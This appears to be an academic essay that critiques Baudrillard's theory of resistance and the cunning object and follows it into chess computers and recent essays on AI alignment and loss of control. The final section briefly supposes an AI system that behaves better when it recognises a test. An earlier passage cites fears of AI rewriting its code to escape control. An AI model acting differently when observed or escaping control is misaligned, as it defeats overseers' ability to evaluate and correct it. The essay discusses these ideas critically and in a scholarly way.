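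Baudrillard's best reply comes at the end of "The Masses", where he compares the public to children. Adults order children to be free and responsible but also obedient. Children respond to the demand for obedience by rebelling, and to the demand for responsibility by acting helpless and silly. Baudrillard thinks both responses are equally forms of resistance. Helplessness may even be the better one at present, because governments and media now mostly want people to speak, vote and take part, so staying silent resists them in a way that demanding a voice does not.

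That is a good argument wherever those in power need participation, but it fails where they are happy to do without it, as when a government gains from its opponents staying at home on election day. Poster prefers the historian Michel de Certeau, who held that ordinary people give their own meanings to the television programmes, goods and streets that others have designed for them. De Certeau also finds resistance in everyday life, but he gives people an active part in it.

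Another of Baudrillard's own examples weakens his argument. In the 1983 interview on the masses in Gane's book, he said that the Soviet Union would have crumbled long before if its citizens had really lived by its official values, and that it survived because everyone treated the bureaucracy as a game and privately mocked it. Yet in the same answer he said that derision destroys the status and prestige of the people in power. He offered no way to tell when derision will preserve a system and when it will discredit its rulers.

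Baudrillard did not claim to have a programme, but he told Bellavance that he was not recommending passivity or a disillusioned retreat. To Gane's interviewers he sounded more hopeful, and predicted that some "infraresistance" would always keep social institutions from working as planned. But if this resistance is always there, nobody has to do anything to bring it about, and it will hinder a good hospital as much as a bad ministry.

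Genosko reads Baudrillard more favourably. He warns against mistaking Baudrillard's description of a society of simulation for surrender to it, and argues that Baudrillard writes from the standpoint of symbolic exchange, in which every gift calls for a return. This answers the charge that Baudrillard approves of what he describes, but not Kellner's other objection, that he leaves people no way to act together.

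Xiang Liu, an editor in Beijing who has translated *Fatal Strategies*, defends Baudrillard differently, by reading the "revolt of the object" as a development of Western Marxism under modern capitalism. Although Baudrillard had broken with Marx ten years earlier, there is a good case for this reading. Marx had argued that in a market economy relations between people look like relations between things, and later Marxists described how things come to rule the people who make them. Baudrillard goes further and drops the expectation that people will regain control. But Marxists had that expectation because they thought things get their power from the way people organize work and trade. If Liu is right about where the idea comes from, people could weaken the object by changing those arrangements, and Baudrillard would have to explain why they can't.

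## Later readings: machines and systems that escape control

By the 1990s, Baudrillard thought that the arrangements through which people work and trade had begun to run themselves. In an interview from that decade, reprinted as Petit and Baudrillard's *Present Considerations* (2008), he says that even the White House only operates a multinational machinery that Bill Gates, the banks and international speculation have reshaped. They all "function in almost total autonomy, following quasi-automatic strategies". He says people at every level believe they are using the system for their own purposes, but he doubts that the system itself has any purpose.

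This reading is easier to believe than the argument of *Fatal Strategies*, because an automatic strategy does not require a cunning object. Thousands of trading programs that sell when prices fall can together bring down a market, even though the programs have no aim of outwitting anyone and their owners didn't want to hurt the market. Something close to this happened on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

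But Baudrillard also told Petit that anyone who tries to correct the system only helps it collapse inwards. After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading halts for single shares whose prices moved too fast, and there is little sign that this made markets less stable. Baudrillard's own example does not support this claim well either. He said that losses at Crédit Lyonnais, a French state-owned bank, would cost taxpayers 180 billion francs. He complained that the state now looked after a failing business as if it were a citizen on welfare, while it told the unemployed to run their lives like a business. The complaint is a good one, but it concerns a government's choice, and another government could have chosen differently.

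According to Gane (2017), in *Ludicity, intelligence and power*, Baudrillard was certain that a general economic collapse had become impossible. The financial crisis of 2008, shortly after his death in March 2007, was a much larger test of this view. It came close to a general collapse, which governments and central banks prevented by rescuing the banks. His forecast held only because they steered a system that they supposedly could not control.

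### Mirrors and screens

Baudrillard still held to the idea of the cunning object. He told Petit that the "objective irony of a world without desire" was far superior to human irony. In *The Perfect Crime*, published in French in 1995, Baudrillard (1996) suggests that people may misunderstand their relation to technology, and that perhaps "the object is seducing us by giving us the illusion of power". The crime of the title is the abolition of the real world by completing and verifying everything in it.

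The book's last chapter, on revenge, draws on a story by Borges in which an empire imprisons the peoples it has defeated behind mirrors and makes them imitate their conquerors. One day they begin to look less like their masters, and eventually they break through the glass. As Gane explains, Baudrillard extends the story to objects, children, the dead, images and women, and says all are ready for a counter-offensive. The list is odd because women can refuse a part that others have written for them, but it is unclear what it would mean for an image to do so.

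Gane shows that Baudrillard later lost faith in this revenge. In 2004 Baudrillard wrote that subjugated peoples had begun to resemble their masters more and more, in a grotesque imitation. He still called this a fatal strategy, but not a victorious one, because it was lethal for both sides. He also wrote that screens had replaced mirrors, and he doubted that anyone could break out from behind a screen. He described post office clerks who had once done manual and mental work and now sat at computers. They put flowers on their terminals, which he compared to weeping over their own graves.

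Another of Baudrillard's late examples comes from the philosopher Günther Anders. In Anders's account, Washington refused General MacArthur's request to use atomic weapons in Korea because computers had analysed the consequences. Baudrillard took this as the moment when human beings gave up their destiny to technological authority. Historians usually attribute the refusal to President Truman and his advisers, who feared a wider war. Even if computers played the part Anders described, somebody still had to decide to follow their advice, and that decision probably saved many lives.

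Gane finds in these late texts an underlying humanism that few readers have noticed. That seems right, and it changes the tone of the theory, since Baudrillard had enjoyed the subject's defeat in 1983 but felt sorry for the clerks twenty years later.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Baudrillard wrote about chess, in which a contest between a human and a machine has a definite result. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the first game of a match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue but won the match by four points to two. In May 1997 an improved version, sometimes called Deeper Blue, beat him by three and a half points to two and a half. *How to Lose to a Chess Playing Computer According to Jean Baudrillard* (Genosko, 2017) brings together Baudrillard's writing on the two matches.

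Baudrillard thought Kasparov won the first match partly because he could play below his full strength. The computer had to "play at the height of its capabilities" on every move, while a person can set a decoy, follow a hunch or, as Kasparov said of himself, play without thinking. Baudrillard advised anyone facing a machine to become "technically incorrect".

In the second match, Kasparov and the computer seemed to have changed places. In Baudrillard's account, Kasparov made himself calculate like a machine, while the computer passed over an obvious move for one that brought no immediate advantage. Kasparov suspected IBM of secretly using human experts to help the computer.

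Both halves of this exchange of roles have simpler explanations than reversibility. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, observed that Kasparov had adopted a special style against computers, which restricted his play and which IBM's team could exploit. The computer's apparent subtlety came from its programmers, as Genosko acknowledges. A team of engineers beat Kasparov with a machine they had built, so the cunning was human. A later match also counts against the advice to play weakly. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, beat Kasparov's successor as world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two.

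In *Impossible Exchange* (1999), Baudrillard treated Kasparov's defeat as good fortune because computers would take over calculation and leave people free for thought, "where the question of winning does not actually arise". Genosko welcomes this as a freedom to fail. Kasparov tried a different division of labour in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played each other, each using a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had earlier beaten Topalov 4–0. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics and that creativity mattered even more. His conclusion partly supports Baudrillard, though Kasparov was still trying to win.

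### Debrix's perfect crime

François Debrix applies Baudrillard's concept of the perfect crime to AI in "AI's Perfect Crime", an essay in the journal *Baudrillard Now* whose most recent references date from spring 2024. Debrix is a political theorist at Virginia Tech who has translated several of Baudrillard's works.

He starts from the common fear that people will lose control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2023 that AI might reason better than people within five years, and that systems able to rewrite their own code might escape control. A study for the US State Department warned of an "extinction-level" threat. Many researchers therefore work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend.

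Debrix thinks they have misunderstood where the threat comes from. In his account, people have long wanted to establish every truth and solve every puzzle, so that nothing in the world resists human reason. They could not finish this work themselves, so they built machines to do it for them. He does not spell out the next step, but it seems to be that a person is a subject only while something remains to discover or dispute. A machine that finished the work would leave the subject with nothing to do. People's obsolescence was therefore part of the project from the start, and Debrix quotes Baudrillard's remark that artificial intelligence is "the final solution to thinking".

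On this view, alignment continues the same project. Programmers who give a machine human moral rules make it more like a person, and it may then apply the rules more strictly than people do. People normally adapt such rules to each case, so a machine that applied them perfectly would leave people less room to act as moral agents. Debrix also cites the journalist Matthew Hutson, who observed that an AI may do exactly what someone asked without giving them what they wanted. Debrix concludes that efforts at alignment are "likely pointless" and interprets the warnings about AI as a kind of mourning for the human subject.

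Hutson's observation brings Debrix close to *Fatal Strategies* (1983), where things follow people's rules further than anyone wanted. But Debrix does not cite that book, and in his essay the subject's own project consumes the subject, whereas Baudrillard's object wins by its own cunning. Debrix's machine only has to be good at its work, so he does not have to explain how an object without a mind can be cunning. He does, however, have to attribute a single hidden purpose to the whole of humanity.

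The people who built AI wanted profits, scientific results or relief from dull work, and few of them can have wanted a finished world. If their work does make people obsolete, that will be unintended, and people can sometimes prevent unintended results that they see coming. *The Perfect Crime* doesn't support Debrix either. Debrix supplies a motive and a perpetrator, but Baudrillard writes in the book that the crime has neither, and that "the crime is never perfect".

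AI also verifies less than the argument requires. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which words are likely to follow others, and its answers can be fluent but false. People who rely on them may end up with more unchecked statements than before. Computers can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a new proof usually raises new questions.

### Whether machines think

Debrix argues at length with Byung-Chul Han, a German-Korean philosopher who denies in his book *Non-things* that AI can think. Han follows Martin Heidegger, for whom the world has a grip on people before they reflect on it. Han believes that thinking begins in this experience and that a computer cannot have it. He says artificial intelligence "may compute very quickly, but it lacks spirit", and that it can only process facts that someone has given it.

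Debrix replies that ChatGPT writes new papers and poems and adjusts them to their readers. He is right about novelty, and the evidence is much stronger now that AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. But novelty doesn't affect Han's main point. Han is asking whether anything matters to a thinker before the thinking starts, and what a system produces cannot settle that. Debrix partly concedes this when he says that probably nobody can tell whether a machine's feeling is real or simulated, though he adds that the same is true of many human beings.

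Baudrillard would have partly agreed with Han. He wrote after Kasparov's defeat that the inhuman can imitate the human perfectly "without ceasing to be inhuman", and he distinguished the intelligence of machines from thought. Han's greatest fear is that people will begin to think mechanically, which is close to what Baudrillard believed had happened to Kasparov. Debrix notices that Han ends up close to Baudrillard's position, but the dispute matters less to Debrix's thesis than he suggests, because an employer who can have a machine write a report does not need to know whether the machine thinks.

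### Unstoppable code and total transparency

Some programmers want their systems to escape control. Shapiro's *Reevaluation of Jean Baudrillard* discusses smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for example by making a payment when a condition is met. They run on a blockchain, a record kept in identical copies on thousands of computers, and Shapiro says the code therefore "cannot be stopped or shut down". A set of these contracts can form an organization that no person directly controls. Shapiro mostly welcomes this because he hopes it will leave less room for greed and corruption, but he also takes seriously the fear of legal scholars Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright that code could displace the law.

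In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million worth of the network's currency from The DAO, the best-known organization of this kind, by exploiting a contract that allowed repeated withdrawals before it updated the balance. The contract had run exactly as its programmers wrote it, which fits *Fatal Strategies* well. But although no single person could stop the code, most of the network's users then agreed to change the shared record and return the money.

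Caruso's *L'intelligenza artificiale ne Il patto di lucidità o l'intelligenza del male* (*Nóema*, 2025) starts from what Baudrillard called integral reality, a world in which everything has become visible and meaningful. AI serves the project of creating such a world by turning things into numbers. Unlike Debrix, Caruso expects the project to fail through its own excess. A complete profile of a child, with biometric data and performance levels, makes people ask what has happened to the child's imagination. An AI told to maximize average happiness might recommend getting rid of sad people, which would scandalize everyone. Caruso recommends watching with lucid irony as such products deflate by themselves. Watching may be enough when a bad recommendation only appears on a screen, but somebody has to intervene if the system can act on it.

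Caruso comes closest to the logic of *Fatal Strategies* (1983), in which an extreme turns into its opposite, but works from Baudrillard's other books. Shapiro relies mainly on *The Mirror of Production* and *Forget Foucault* (1977). Neither Caruso, Shapiro nor Debrix applies hypertelia to AI. Anyone who did would have to show that companies keep enlarging their AI systems after the systems stop serving an outside purpose, which is difficult while customers are paying to use them.

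### Slowing AI down and aligning it

Debrix says that hardly any institute, company or government "seriously wishes to slow down AI". His own essay includes a possible exception. The study for the State Department urged the American government to intervene, and he quotes a promise that the president would ask Congress for a law on the risks. He dismisses such efforts as "feel-good" moments, and a government can indeed manage the risks of a technology without slowing it down.

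A company's refusal to slow down would also be weak evidence of what it wants. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason to carry on even if it would like everybody to slow down. Rivalry therefore explains the race at least as well as a hidden wish for obsolescence does. Governments can sometimes restrain such rivalry, as they did with nuclear arsenals.

Debrix's doubts about alignment are harder to test, because nobody can directly measure whether a system has the goals its developers intended. Researchers can measure how it behaves, though, and Debrix himself says that ChatGPT will not write a university-level paper for someone who wants a high school one. Its developers trained it to follow such requests, so "pointless" is too strong a word for attempts to influence how these systems behave.

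But a system can follow requests without having the right goals. It may behave better when it recognizes a test, and good behaviour on easy tasks may not carry over to harder ones. Obedience also does not resolve Debrix's worry about machines that apply moral rules too perfectly, because such a machine would be doing exactly what its programmers told it.
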